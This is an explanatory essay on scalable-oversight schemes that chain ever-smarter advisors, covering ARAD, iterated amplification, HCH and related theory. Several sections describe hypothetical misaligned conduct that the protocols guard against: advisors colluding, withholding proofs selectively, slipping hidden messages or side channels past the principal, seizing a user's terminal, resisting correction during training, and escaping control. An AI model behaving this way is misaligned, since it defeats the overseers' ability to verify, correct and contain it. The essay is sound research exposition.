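# Chains of ever-smarter advisors as a way to align AI, and whether their limit is safe

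## What the scheme tries to solve and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence pursue the aims that people intend for it. Many current methods depend on a person who can tell good behaviour from bad. That person demonstrates a task or rates the system's attempts, and training pushes the system towards what they showed or preferred. These methods stop working when the task is too hard for anyone to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described such tasks as "beyond human scale" and gave as examples economic policy, research at the scientific frontier and the security of a large computer network. A person could judge an economic policy by looking at growth some years later, but that feedback comes too slowly to train on. The usual substitute is a measure that is quicker to obtain but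 less closely tied to the goal, and a system that optimises it hard enough may, for instance, learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system, and it remains unsolved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it as a research priority and identifies a core gap: nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that would do the overseeing. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the field has made progress in limited settings, but there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

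Some alignment proposals use a chain of advisors, each slightly more capable than the last. A person cannot check a system vastly more capable than she is, but she may be able to check one that is only a little more capable, provided she has time and sets the rules. Together they can do more than she could alone, and a copy of the pair could then check a system that is slightly more capable still. The clearest statement of the idea is Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation (ARAD), which Cole Wyeth wrote with Abram Demski in 2025. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is an older, related proposal. Wyeth has since said that he doubts ARAD is workable as an alignment plan, partly because a language model can retain the results of an enormous amount of computation from its training, which makes it hard to set a sensible limit on the computation used to produce its advice. He still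 regards ARAD as a simplified version of the alignment problem on which theorists may make progress. The theoretical question is whether such a chain, carried far enough, would lead to a good outcome.

### Raising intelligence and leaving the brain

Wyeth and Demski separate two sub-problems. The first is how to raise an agent's intelligence without changing its values. They observe that a person can study decision theory, become better at making decisions and still want what she wanted before. Most people also expect to benefit from more time to think. Explaining why this works would go a long way towards solving alignment.

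Wyeth had approached the same point in an earlier post, *Is alignment reducible to becoming more coherent?*, which treats alignment as a kind of "rationality enhancement". A system interacts with a user, through a protocol she can trust, to work out what she would want on reflection. The system should let her preferences change as she learns more without steering them, which is difficult. Thinking may itself change her values. Someone who reasons her way out of the propaganda she grew up with may end up with aims her younger self would have rejected, and whether this counts as a failure depends on which self sets the standard.

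The second sub-problem is moving human values from a brain to a computer. Nobody can improve a human brain very far, so a highly capable system with human values would have to do most of its thinking on a machine. Wyeth and Demski propose to transfer the values by training a model to imitate the person. They rely on an argument by Michael K. Cohen and Marcus Hutter that this kind of training is probably "existentially safe", meaning it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

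Wyeth argued that solving both sub-problems would be enough to solve alignment. Separating them is useful even to people who disagree with him, because one half can fail without the other. Whatever she thinks of advisors, a critic may reject the second half because she thinks no imitation can capture how a person learns over months and years. Someone with great faith in imitation may see little need for the first half.

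### A business owner and her consultant

The owner of a haulage firm might hire a consultant who understands routes, contracts and finance somewhat better than she does. She could not fully check his work, and she would not know whether a competitor was also paying him.

The owner is the *principal*, the agent whose values the process is meant to preserve. The consultant is the *advisor*, a somewhat smarter system that the principal consults without having to trust it. The *capability gap* is how much smarter the advisor is. If the gap is small, the owner can follow the consultant's reasoning after a week of study, even though she would not have found the plan herself, but if it is large, his plan could contain a trap she would not find however long she studied it.

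She protects herself with an *advice protocol*, a set of rules for what she may ask, what the consultant may answer and when she may use the answer. She might decide in advance to ask only for delivery routes, accept them only as a list of roads and distances, and throw away any covering letter. Good routes are hard to find, but she can check that the new set is shorter than the old one by adding up the distances. The protocol also needs a rule for what to do when he doesn't answer, because a consultant who never lies can still mislead her by answering only when the true answer suits him.

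Research on language models already studies a similar arrangement called consultancy. One model makes the case for an answer, and a less capable judge can question it before deciding whether the answer is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews the experiments. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, both human and machine judges were less accurate than under debate, in which two models defend opposing answers. In the human consultancies, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. As a remedy, the paper proposes a protocol, in the sense used here, in which the user accepts an answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes.

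If each of three such checks lets through one false claim in ten, the three together let through one in a thousand, provided that they are independent. The owner can make her checks independent by choosing invoices at random after the consultant has handed over his accounts. If he knows beforehand which ones she will inspect, he can prepare those.

She could also become more capable through *amplification*, which means giving an agent time, tools or copies of itself to consult. She could take a month over each decision, buy better software or, if that were possible, put ten copies of herself in charge of ten depots. Her copies share her aims, so she has less reason to fear deception from them than from an advisor. But all the added ability has to come from the way the copies work together, whereas an advisor brings ability from outside.

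Suppose the owner and the consultant now make excellent decisions, but slowly. The owner has a new manager study the record of their decisions until the manager can reach the same ones within the hour. This is *distillation*, training one model to reproduce the behaviour of a slower or more complex system, and the manager is the *successor*. The training is also *imitation learning*, because the manager's only goal is to act as the demonstrators, here the owner and the consultant, would. If the manager were also paid a bonus for profit, the training would no longer be pure imitation, and the manager would have a reason to find profitable decisions that the owner would have hated.

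The guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which summarises Christiano's scheme, describes a trade-off between training on a reward and training by imitation. Rewarding a system for eventual consequences can lead it to discover methods that no human would have found. But the reward never captures everything people care about, and even an almost correct reward can lead to disaster when a system pursues it fully. Imitation keeps a system within the range of known human behaviour, which greatly reduces the risk but does not remove it, and also limits the system's ability. A chain can raise that limit because each model imitates something more capable than the last.

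The new manager now takes the owner's place, hires a slightly cleverer consultant and starts again. One round of consulting an advisor and distilling the pair is a *stage*. With P₀ for the human, Pₙ for the principal at stage n and Aₙ for that stage's advisor, the recipe is

Pₙ₊₁ = Distill(Pₙ + Aₙ).

The *limit* is whatever Pₙ approaches as n grows, even if no one could run the process that far. The *alignment tax* is the capability, time or money that a developer gives up by building a system the safer way. It puts the owner at a disadvantage whenever a competitor hires the cleverest consultant available and simply follows his advice.

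The case for trusting the limit has the form of a proof by induction. If P₀ has the right values and no stage changes them, every later principal has them too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a short version for Christiano's scheme, in which the stronger system stays aligned because all its capabilities and behaviour originate in human supervision. No one has demonstrated that they do. The claim would be false if distillation added something the supervision did not contain, and it would not be reassuring if a clever advisor had already misled the supervisor.

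### From bootstrapping to AlphaGo Zero

Christiano described an early form of the idea in December 2014 and called it bootstrapping. He was considering machines that choose whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. This approach works best when the overseer is very smart, so he needed a source of smart overseers. In his example, a machine called Arthur evaluates a possible action by predicting how a human called Hugh would rate it if asked. Hugh may consult Arthur while working out his rating. Hugh also oversees that second instance of Arthur, again with Arthur's help, so the definition contains an infinite regress.

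Nobody has to write out the regress, because the system learns a model of Hugh's judgement from his replies. Each time Arthur proposes an action, the system actually asks Hugh with some probability, and his reply becomes training data. Arthur is of little use at first, but as the data accumulate, Hugh and Arthur together become a more intelligent overseer and supply better data. Christiano expected this process to continue until it reached the limits of the available technology, well past the point where Hugh alone could have kept up.

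In 2017 two groups showed how powerful a loop of this general shape can be in board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a method for the connection game Hex and compares it to a person whose slow study of positions improves her intuition, which then guides her later study. The slow part was a tree search, a program that plays out many possible continuations before it chooses a move. The fast part was a neural network, the apprentice, which learned to predict the search's choices. The apprentice came to play about as well as the search it imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the network guided the search towards promising moves, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network made the search half as fast, but the extra time does not explain the result, because doubling the plain search's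 simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

In their account, progress depended on how far the improved expert was ahead of the apprentice and how closely the next apprentice matched that expert. Both quantities have counterparts in a chain of advisors, where they matter for safety as well as speed.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, is the example that most writers on the subject use. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a single network that takes a board position and returns move probabilities p and a forecast v of who will win. Guided by the network, a search of 1,600 simulations produces better move probabilities π. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, which yields a winner z, and training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

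l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second pulls the moves the network suggests without search towards those the search favoured, and the third, with its constant c, keeps the parameters small. The next search is stronger because it uses the improved network. Starting from random play, the program trained for about three days and 4.9 million games, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

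In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano took AlphaGo Zero's training loop as a proof of concept for alignment. The search amplifies the network, training distils the search back into the network, and the pair moves toward a fixed point, where further search would no longer change the network's choices. If someone could replace the search with an improvement step that preserved alignment, the same loop would produce a system that is both powerful and aligned. Christiano thought that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting an already aligned agent think for longer might.

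The fixed point is an idealisation even in Go. After 40 days of training, a larger version of the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, so a gap of 2,130 points shows that the network had still not learned a great deal of what search could do.

A more serious weakness of the analogy is that the rules of Go provide an external check on training. They determine who wins a simulated game even when both sides play badly. Christiano and colleagues name the lack of an external objective as the key difference between their method and this kind of training. Their 2018 experiments showed that the loop can learn efficiently without one, but only on five small algorithmic tasks and with a hand-written program in place of the human. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, added that people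 usually judge a Go program only by its ability to win, and so overlook the difference between a capable system and an aligned one.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification | A chain of advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of improvement | Tree search | A human who divides a question among copies of the model | A separate advisor, slightly smarter than the principal |
| What the next model learns from | The search's preferred moves and the winner of the game | The answers of the human and the copies | The actions of the principal and the advisor |
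| Outside measure of success | The rules of Go | None | None for the whole task, though the principal may be able to check single pieces of advice |

Researchers currently use the loop to make AI systems more capable. For example, *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on the Hex work to train language models to reason. Whether the systems the loop produces are aligned is disputed.

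### Four views of where the chain ends

Wyeth and Demski originally held that the chain is safe if the first principal is careful, clever and knows the rules for taking advice thoroughly. A second view, which grew out of Christiano's work, is that a chain built from copies of the principal can be trusted. Its ideal form is HCH, a human who can consult copies of himself, each of whom can do the same. Wyeth moved towards a third view in a later post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which drops the advisor and argues that a faithful copy of the principal is enough. By then he found it very hard to imagine how anyone could verify that an advisor was no smarter than expected. The fourth view is that no such chain can be trusted, with or without copies, because a mistake at any stage passes to a successor more capable than the people who would have to notice it.

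## The Wyeth and Demski proposal, and why its authors thought the limit could be safe

When Wyeth published ARAD in 2025, he called it his first serious attempt at an alignment research programme in which he could find no critical flaw. He added that it was probably wrong and that nobody had yet tried hard to break it. He now treats ARAD as a simplified problem for theorists, not a workable plan, but his and Demski's 2025 argument is still the most explicit case for expecting a chain of advisors to end well.

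### One stage, step by step

The first principal is a human whose values the developers endorse. A committee could fill the role, though Wyeth and Demski expected that to be harder. The developers then build an advisor slightly smarter than the principal. Language models improve faster at some tasks than at others, so it may be hard to train one that is a little better than a person at everything. The earliest advisors might therefore be people with access to a language model. It does no harm if an advisor lags behind the principal in some respects, but one that turns out much smarter than intended is a serious danger, so the developers would have to test its abilities rigorously.

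The advisor gets its intelligence from ordinary AI training. The developers have a method that could produce a much smarter system in one go, but they deliberately run it only a little at a time. Wyeth conceded that the alignment tax would be fairly high, but did not think it was the proposal's weak point.

The principal and the advisor communicate under the advice protocol, parts of which software may enforce. Its purpose is to guarantee that the advice she uses will not harm her in expectation, by the standard of her own values. If U stands for how good an outcome is by those values, the aim is roughly

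E[U if she takes advice under the protocol] ≥ E[U if she ignores the advisor]

for every advisor within the permitted capability gap, including one that wants to harm her. A single piece of advice may still turn out badly, just as a bet at good odds may lose.

One critic objected that human values are too complicated for any mathematical guarantee. Wyeth replied that nobody has to write U down. He wants a proof that holds for any principal, whatever she values, much as a proof that a cipher is secure holds for any message. This answers the objection about values, but the proof would still need assumptions about how advice can affect its reader, and people are hard to model. Wyeth and Demski illustrated the idea only with small gambling problems, and Wyeth said that most of the mathematics, including the design of the protocol, remained to be done.

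The developers train the advisor to give advice that the principal can use, which is a stricter target than giving good advice. If she needs ten linked results before she can rely on a conclusion and the advisor proves only nine, a score for completed proofs would be 90%, but she could use none of them. An advisor with its own aims could exploit this looser score by failing only where it suited those aims. Wyeth and Demski therefore proposed training on a lower bound on the advisor's usefulness, so that withholding a proof would lower its score. They expected ordinary machine-learning engineering to produce advisors that search as hard as they can.

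If the protocol works, the principal and the advisor form a single agent that pursues the principal's values. The developers record what this joint agent does and train a successor to imitate it. Wyeth regarded unfaithful imitation as mainly an engineering problem, although he could not rule out obstacles that engineers would be unable to remove. A reader asked how one human could generate enough examples for the first successor, which would later face situations unlike any in the record. Wyeth answered that he expected engineers to solve this before any system became dangerous. Most of the scheme could also run without imitation, but the alignment tax would be higher.

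### Two stages on a railway

Suppose an engineer is responsible for the signals at a busy railway junction. She has written four programs that would each let more trains through per hour than the current one. She believes at least one of them never sends two trains onto the same track, but she cannot prove it. Her advisor, a colleague who works with a language model, is somewhat better at such proofs than she is.

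She writes the safety requirement as a mathematical statement about each program and breaks it into smaller statements. Before her colleague sees any of these, she fixes the order in which she will ask for their proofs. For each statement he may return a proof or nothing. A proof checker, a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows by the rules of logic, then reports whether the proof is valid. She reads only the report and deletes the proof, so he cannot use it to send her a hidden message. If he fails to prove some part of a program safe, she does not install that program.

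He completes the proofs for two of the four programs, and she installs the faster one. He could have steered her by withholding the proofs for a program he disliked. That could have left her with a slower program, but under the requirement she wrote down it could not have caused a collision, because she was willing to install any program with a complete proof.

The pair does the same for many other junctions. The developers record which statements she requested, what her colleague proved, and which programs she installed or refused. They then train a successor on the record. The successor must reproduce her colleague's contribution as well as hers, so it has to be able to find such proofs itself.

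In the second stage the successor is the principal, and it takes on a region with forty junctions, where a delay at one affects the rest. The proofs are now so long that the old checker would need weeks for each. A faster checker exists, but a flaw in it might let a false proof through. The successor can handle proofs about software of this size, so it proves that the faster checker accepts only valid proofs and checks that proof with the old checker. It then consults a new advisor, smarter than itself, under the same rules but with the faster checker. The developers record the new pair and train the next successor.

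The proof checker cannot protect either principal from an omission in the requirement. If the engineer forgot that a heavy goods train needs a longer braking distance on a wet slope, every proof could be valid and the program could still be dangerous. The successor may also have learned too little about when to refuse. If the engineer turned down only a handful of programs in a thousand, the record contains few examples of refusal, the behaviour that safety depends on most.

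### The nested limit

With perfect imitation, each successor would behave exactly like the pair it replaced. Someone could then describe the final system as if every earlier participant were still inside it. The human consults the first advisor. The two of them decide together whether and how to consult a smarter one, those three decide about the next, and so on. In the notation of the recipe, the structure is

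(((P₀ + A₀) + A₁) + A₂) + …

Wyeth and Demski call the human at the centre the inner principal. The capability gap between her and the newest advisor grows without end, but each advisor is only slightly smarter than the group that decides whether to consult it. If every earlier stage has worked, that group also has her values. Wyeth and Demski rely on both points when they say that the limit could be safe.

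Wyeth thought the structure was safe if the inner principal was very careful, very clever and wise. By wise he meant that she knows the protocol, including the mathematics behind it, so well that it is second nature. She also has to be a good person, because the process would preserve bad aims as faithfully as good ones. Wyeth and Demski described their ideal recruits as "brilliant warrior monks". They hoped to relax the requirement that the principal be good by running the process with many principals in parallel.

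These demands are high because the guarantee covers only advice that the principal takes under the protocol. The guarantee would no longer apply if the railway engineer read one of the deleted proofs out of curiosity, or agreed to hear her colleague explain why a particular program was best. Her successor would learn from the record that such exceptions were acceptable, and would then make them with a smarter advisor.

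Wyeth supported his confidence by comparing the advisor to an equally intelligent person who was shut in a box and thought 1.5 times as fast as he did. He believed that with enough care he could take this person's advice and avoid being seriously misled. He could ignore anything he could not check, and the person would have some reason to help as long as they shared some interests. He expected a wiser recipient to cope with a larger gap. The comparison is plausible for a single advisor and a careful adult with a lifetime of ordinary experience. But from the second stage onwards the principal is a copy running on a computer, and the copy would need the same judgement in much stranger conditions.

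### How a weaker advisor can help with a stronger one

The nested structure is useful only if consulting the weaker advisor makes it safer to consult the stronger one. Wyeth and Demski explain why, in general, it does not help to ask the weaker advisor for a complete proof that a certain kind of advice is safe to take. A proof's validity does not depend on who finds it, and the stronger advisor can find any proof the weaker one can. The principal could therefore ask the stronger advisor for the proof, check it and then take the advice, without consulting the weaker advisor at all.

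The weaker advisor therefore has to supply something that she could not safely accept from the stronger one. It can do this because it is less able to set a trap that she would miss. Wyeth and Demski gave five examples, starting with the least ambitious.

The principal can use the weaker advisor for practice. Proof checking takes skill, mostly in stating exactly what one wants proved. An engineer who forgets about braking distances should discover this kind of mistake while working with an advisor that has only a modest ability to exploit it.

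She can also have the weaker advisor look for security flaws in the software that will connect her to the stronger one. The railway successor's proof about the faster checker is one example of this work. Another is a search for side channels, which are unintended routes by which information gets in or out of a system, such as the time a program takes to reply. A report that no side channel exists is only as reliable as the search behind it. The principal has less to fear if the searcher is barely smarter than she is, though even a weak advisor could hide what it found.

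A more ambitious use is to let the weaker advisor propose a new protocol, within limits the principal sets, and prove it safe. Wyeth and Demski warned against accepting such a proposal from a superintelligence, even with a valid proof. Many protocols might satisfy a formal definition of safety, and a superintelligence could choose one with a side channel that the definition does not cover. The weaker advisor has the same freedom to choose but is less able to find a harmful protocol.

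When a useful claim has no proof, the principal may ask for a heuristic argument, a reasoned case that the claim is very probably true. Mathematicians have such arguments for many unproved statements about prime numbers. If the arguments were strong enough, the principal might trust a protocol that she could not formally verify. Wyeth and Demski regarded this as an open research question. Existing checkers can certify proofs but not heuristic arguments, so a skilled advisor has more room to persuade the principal.

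The most ambitious use is advice on rationality itself, such as how to weigh evidence or decide under uncertainty. Reasoning better would help the principal design the next protocol. But this advice also changes how she judges all later advice, so a subtle error in it would be hard for her to notice afterwards. Wyeth and Demski thought that giving such advice properly would depend on progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how to tell good solutions from bad ones.

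Practice and the search for security flaws could begin with existing tools. They would help most with questions that someone can state exactly. The engineer can ask whether a program meets a requirement, but no advisor could prove to her that a new line would be good for the towns along it. To use the chain for such decisions, she would need heuristic arguments or better principles of reasoning, and nobody yet knows how to get either safely from an advisor she does not trust.

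### Cooperation between advisors

Advisors might collude against the principal. A weaker advisor could recommend a protocol that looked sound but gave the stronger one more influence than she realised, or it could manoeuvre her into a position where consulting the stronger one seemed her only option. It might do so hoping to share whatever the stronger advisor gained.

Wyeth and Demski accepted that advice about later protocols is especially vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. They suspected that a very conservative protocol could prevent it by restricting which proposals for later protocols the principal may read. Wyeth added that the principal should never let an advisor design the next protocol on its own, and that advisors should not send messages to one another. He suggested imagining each advisor in a small dark room where theorems come in and verified proofs go out, and allowing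 it more freedom only with good reason. These restrictions would make each stage considerably slower.

Another critic pointed out that advisors would not need to bargain if they all had the same wrong goal. Wyeth thought this very unlikely, because each advisor would come from a separate training run. He also argued that a weaker advisor would have reason to hesitate, since it would be at a disadvantage once a stronger one had escaped. Separate runs are only a partial safeguard, because advisors may share many traits, including faults, if the same developers train them for the same purpose with similar methods and data.

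### Possible end points and the chance of failure

Wyeth and Demski denied that ARAD simply hands the alignment problem over to an AI. They argued that a wise principal would not accept a complete alignment plan that an advisor had invented by itself, only pieces that she could verify. They did think that a successor might eventually solve alignment. Unlike an advisor, a successor is supposed to share the principal's values, so its work would be closer to that of a human researcher who had become much more capable.

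They also described end points that do not require a solution. A successor might help to carry out a "pivotal act", meaning an action that prevents or substantially delays further progress towards strong superintelligence. Or, if the alignment tax stayed low enough, aligned successors might be able to compete with recklessly built superintelligences, though Wyeth and Demski considered this a long shot. In all these cases the chain has to go only far enough to reach its goal, so its behaviour at the limit matters less than its behaviour over perhaps a handful of stages.

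Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everything were done right. His main worry was that a distilled principal might go insane. The copy could be inaccurate, the isolation and unnatural conditions of a simulated life could damage it, or it might read advice that disrupted its mind. He thought such a failure was reasonably likely to happen near the human level of ability, where people might still recover from it. He also wrote that it would be better not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) any time soon.

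The 25% is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, and it assumes that the developers make no mistakes. If they had an 80% chance of doing everything right, and any mistake led to catastrophe, the total risk would be 40%.

### What ARAD takes from other work

Wyeth credits most of the core ideas to other researchers. He took the pattern of repeated consultation and distillation from HCH and iterated amplification, both of which he considered highly unstable. The advice protocol is his attempt to make the consultation step stable.

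Wyeth took the view of alignment as a way of becoming smarter from Demski and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Demski and Garrabrant had written together about how an agent can hand its work to a more capable successor. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* describes the need for a theory that covers both a human who builds an extremely intelligent AI and an agent that far outgrows its past self through years of learning. It also describes a problem that ARAD inherits. Nobody can yet say exactly what it would mean for a successor not to be malicious, which is a more basic difficulty than the risk that one might be.

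Wyeth considered superimitation the proposal closest to his own. Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, defines it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A superimitator receives another agent's policy, the full rule for what that agent would do in any situation, and pursues the same goals significantly better. Given the policy of a club chess player, a superimitator would work out that she was trying to win and play stronger moves, whereas an ordinary imitator would copy her blunders.

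Kosoy points out that an observer could presumably infer an agent's goals almost perfectly only if the agent already pursued them perfectly, which would leave nothing to improve. If the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred goals might cancel the benefit of pursuing them more skilfully. She suggests giving the imitator an advantage, such as better computing hardware, that would let it run calculations the original agent could not.

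Her full alignment protocol, now called Computational Superimitation, remains informal. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would identify the agents in it, pick out its user among them and infer what the user wants. It would then choose the policy that does best on average across the hypotheses. The AI would recognise its user by the close two-way influence between them early in its existence. It would serve the goals its user had before it began to influence her, so it would gain nothing by changing her.

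ARAD also aims to build something that pursues a person's goals better than she can, but in ARAD the improvement comes from the advisor, and the distillation step is plain imitation. This avoids having to infer her goals from her behaviour, but it requires trusting that the protocol kept the advisor from altering them.

### How Wyeth's view of the difficulty changed

In the companion post to ARAD, *Is alignment reducible to becoming more coherent?*, Wyeth discussed a simple suggestion of Demski's for telling a machine whose wishes to follow. The machine would learn the preferences expressed through one computer terminal. It might then seize the terminal and issue commands that were easy to satisfy. Wyeth thought this problem was manageable because a change of user would show up as a sudden inconsistency in the preferences expressed there, and a carefully designed machine would have no incentive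 to cause one.

He was less hopeful in a later essay, *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, where RL means reinforcement learning, or training by reward. He lists the terminal among the shortcuts that may fail to match what people intend, because a machine that took it over might in effect become its own principal. His main argument is that human preferences are so rich that a machine probably has to be competent before it can learn them, or even learn to care about them. But a sufficiently competent machine can already interfere with its own training. Engineers normally fix a flawed system by deploying it, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, which they can't do once the system can resist correction.

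This affects ARAD mostly through the advisor. The proposal is meant to work without an aligned advisor, so the advisor never has to learn everything the principal wants. But the developers still have to train it to be useful, and the 2025 argument relied on the assumption that normal engineering would stop it from holding back during training. If competent systems tend to interfere with correction, that assumption is weakest for the smartest advisors and strongest in the early stages, when the advisor is close to human level and people can still retrain it.

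Wyeth later argued that an aligned AI must contain something like a copy of the person it serves. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats a slightly smarter advisor in a box as a possible exception. The box and the advisor together might serve a user's goals, even if the advisor did not share them. Wyeth expected the exception to matter little in practice, because he could not see how anyone would rigorously prove a given level of intelligence safe for any real-world task.

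## The older version built from copies of the principal

Christiano's older scheme has no separate advisor. The human consults copies of herself, or models trained to act as she would.

### A human who can consult copies of himself

Christiano described the ideal form in January 2016 and republished it as *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018). A human called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh is consulting copies of himself. Christiano offered HCH as a precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment". He added that it had plenty of problems but that he knew of nothing better.

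The definition is easiest to follow from the bottom up. Let H(q, M) be the answer a human gives to question q when she can put questions of her own to M. Then

HCH₀(q) = H(q, nobody)

HCH_d(q) = H(q, HCH_{d−1}) for d = 1, 2, 3, …

At depth 0, the principal answers alone. At depth 1, she can consult copies of herself who answer alone, and at depth 2, those copies can consult copies of their own. HCH is the limit of HCH_d, the version with depth d, as d grows.

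Suppose a transport planner has to compare two designs for a city's transit system, an example from Christiano and colleagues. Each copy may ask three questions, and there are four levels below the planner. She asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The copy working on usefulness asks three others which passengers each design serves, how many it can carry and how often it will break down. There are nine copies at that level, 27 at the next and 81 at the bottom, where they have nobody to consult. The planner's verdict therefore rests on

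1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

human-sized answers, including her own. In general, a tree with b questions per copy and depth d contains (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) answers. If each copy works for 15 minutes, this tree does about 30 hours of work, but the planner reads only three short reports. Two thirds of the answers come from the bottom level, and a copy there may not even know that its question has to do with choosing a transit system.

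The infinite version has no bottom level, so it needs a different definition. HCH is then any way of answering questions, M, that satisfies

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

Mathematicians call such an M a fixed point. Depending on the human's habits, there may be many fixed points or none. If the planner always passes her question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any reply satisfies the equation. If she asks a copy the same yes-or-no question and then says the opposite, no reply satisfies it. One reader raised a worse possibility, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined unless every chain of questions ends, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions. Another reader suggested requiring every question to be smaller, in some strict sense, than the one it came from. This guarantees that the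 chains end, but the human has to find smaller questions that help.

Even with that rule, the infinite version is a training target, not a program anyone could run. It would need unlimited copies of one person, each frozen in time while the copies below it worked out a reply. Christiano therefore defined versions someone could build. In one, a prediction algorithm predicts what the human would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. This system cannot be more capable than the algorithm it uses, and he suspected it would be less capable. In another, developers use rewards to train a system to produce the answers the human would rate most highly after consulting that same system. He thought this one could probably match the underlying algorithm.

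He hoped these systems would still reflect the human's enlightened judgement if she was "suitably prudent and wise". He also saw that the more guarded she is about what she asks and believes, the more likely the system is to serve her interests, but the less it can do.

### Weak and strong HCH

In *weak HCH*, each consultation is one question and one answer. The copy knows only what the question contains and remembers nothing from earlier questions. In *strong HCH*, the human can continue a conversation with the same copy, and the copies share stored material that may be too long for any of them to read. Many writers use plain "HCH" for the weak version, but Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

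Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide thinking among many people, worked out what each version would require in practice. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* assumes workers who have 15 minutes each. A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 could ask others to multiply 5,019 by 300, by 50 and by 1, and then add up the replies:

1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669.

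Weak HCH is enough here because every part of the problem fits into a short message. It fails even at a simple task like sorting a list of a million items, because nobody could read the list in 15 minutes or copy it into a question. A *pointer*, which is a short label that stands for stored data, solves this. A worker can pass the pointer on unopened, or open it and find a few items and pointers to the rest.

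A pointer can also stand for another worker at a particular moment in a conversation, which lets workers ask follow-up questions. Nobody can return a real person to an earlier state of mind, so Ought proposed giving the written record to a new worker, who would continue from there. Anything the first worker understood but did not write down would be lost.

### What such trees could compute

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, asked how hard a problem HCH could solve if everything worked perfectly. He used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the problem gets longer. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) makes strong assumptions: the human can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, the trained model is optimal, and the human can consult it freely during training. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every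 problem in the class, the human has a strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answer. She does not have to be able to check that answer.

| Class | Problems it contains | Scheme that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length | Imitating one human |
| PSPACE | Those it can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than that, however long it takes | Debate between two models |
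| EXP | Those it can solve in a number of steps that grows exponentially | Weak HCH |
| R | Every yes-or-no problem that a program can always settle in finite time | Strong HCH |

Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so a scheme might solve harder problems than the table shows. He first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Each copy receives a description of the whole tape, carries out one step and passes the new description to the next copy. The method works only while the tape is short enough to describe in a question.

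The follow-up paper *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) removes that limit with a method in which no copy describes the whole tape. To find the machine's state at step i, a copy asks what state the machine was in at step i − 1 and which symbols were under and beside the reading head then, and applies the machine's rule. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second, but the number of its last step has only 31 digits, so even a question about that step fits on one line. Strong HCH reaches R because pointers let the copies handle a tape of any length.

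One reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* used these results to argue against relying on HCH. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems this hard in general, so nobody can train the optimal models that the proofs assume. If the case for HCH's safety also depends on optimal models, it does not cover the models people will have. Another reader replied that it is still useful to know where training would lead if it worked perfectly, as it is for other learning methods. He also thought that P was a poor stand-in for a human, because people can solve small cases of some very hard problems but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy in theory.

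Hubinger's proofs show that copies answering small questions can, in principle, add up to a powerful mind, which answers one objection to HCH. But the copies reach this power by carrying out steps of a program without knowing what it is for, so their good character has no influence on what the program does. The case for HCH's safety assumes that the human understands her part of the work and applies her own judgement to it. Hubinger's results do not show how capable a tree of people working in that way could be.

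### Where the new ability comes from

Iterated amplification is a way to train a model towards HCH without ever building the tree. A human H works on a question with k copies of the current model X, and the next model learns to reproduce the answer they reach together:

Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(H + k copies of Xₙ).

Suppose k = 3 and the first model, X₀, is useless. The human works alone in the first round, so X₁ imitates one human. X₂ imitates a human with three such helpers, or four humans. The next three models imitate 13, 40 and 121 humans. If distillation were perfect, a single model would contain the planner's whole tree after five rounds, and it would not take 30 hours to answer.

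In ARAD the new ability comes from the advisor, which may be hostile. Iterated amplification has no outside advisor, so the copies have to produce all of the new ability by working together. This removes the danger that an advisor deceives the principal, but the copies may be unable to improve any further, or they may produce something harmful that none of them intended.

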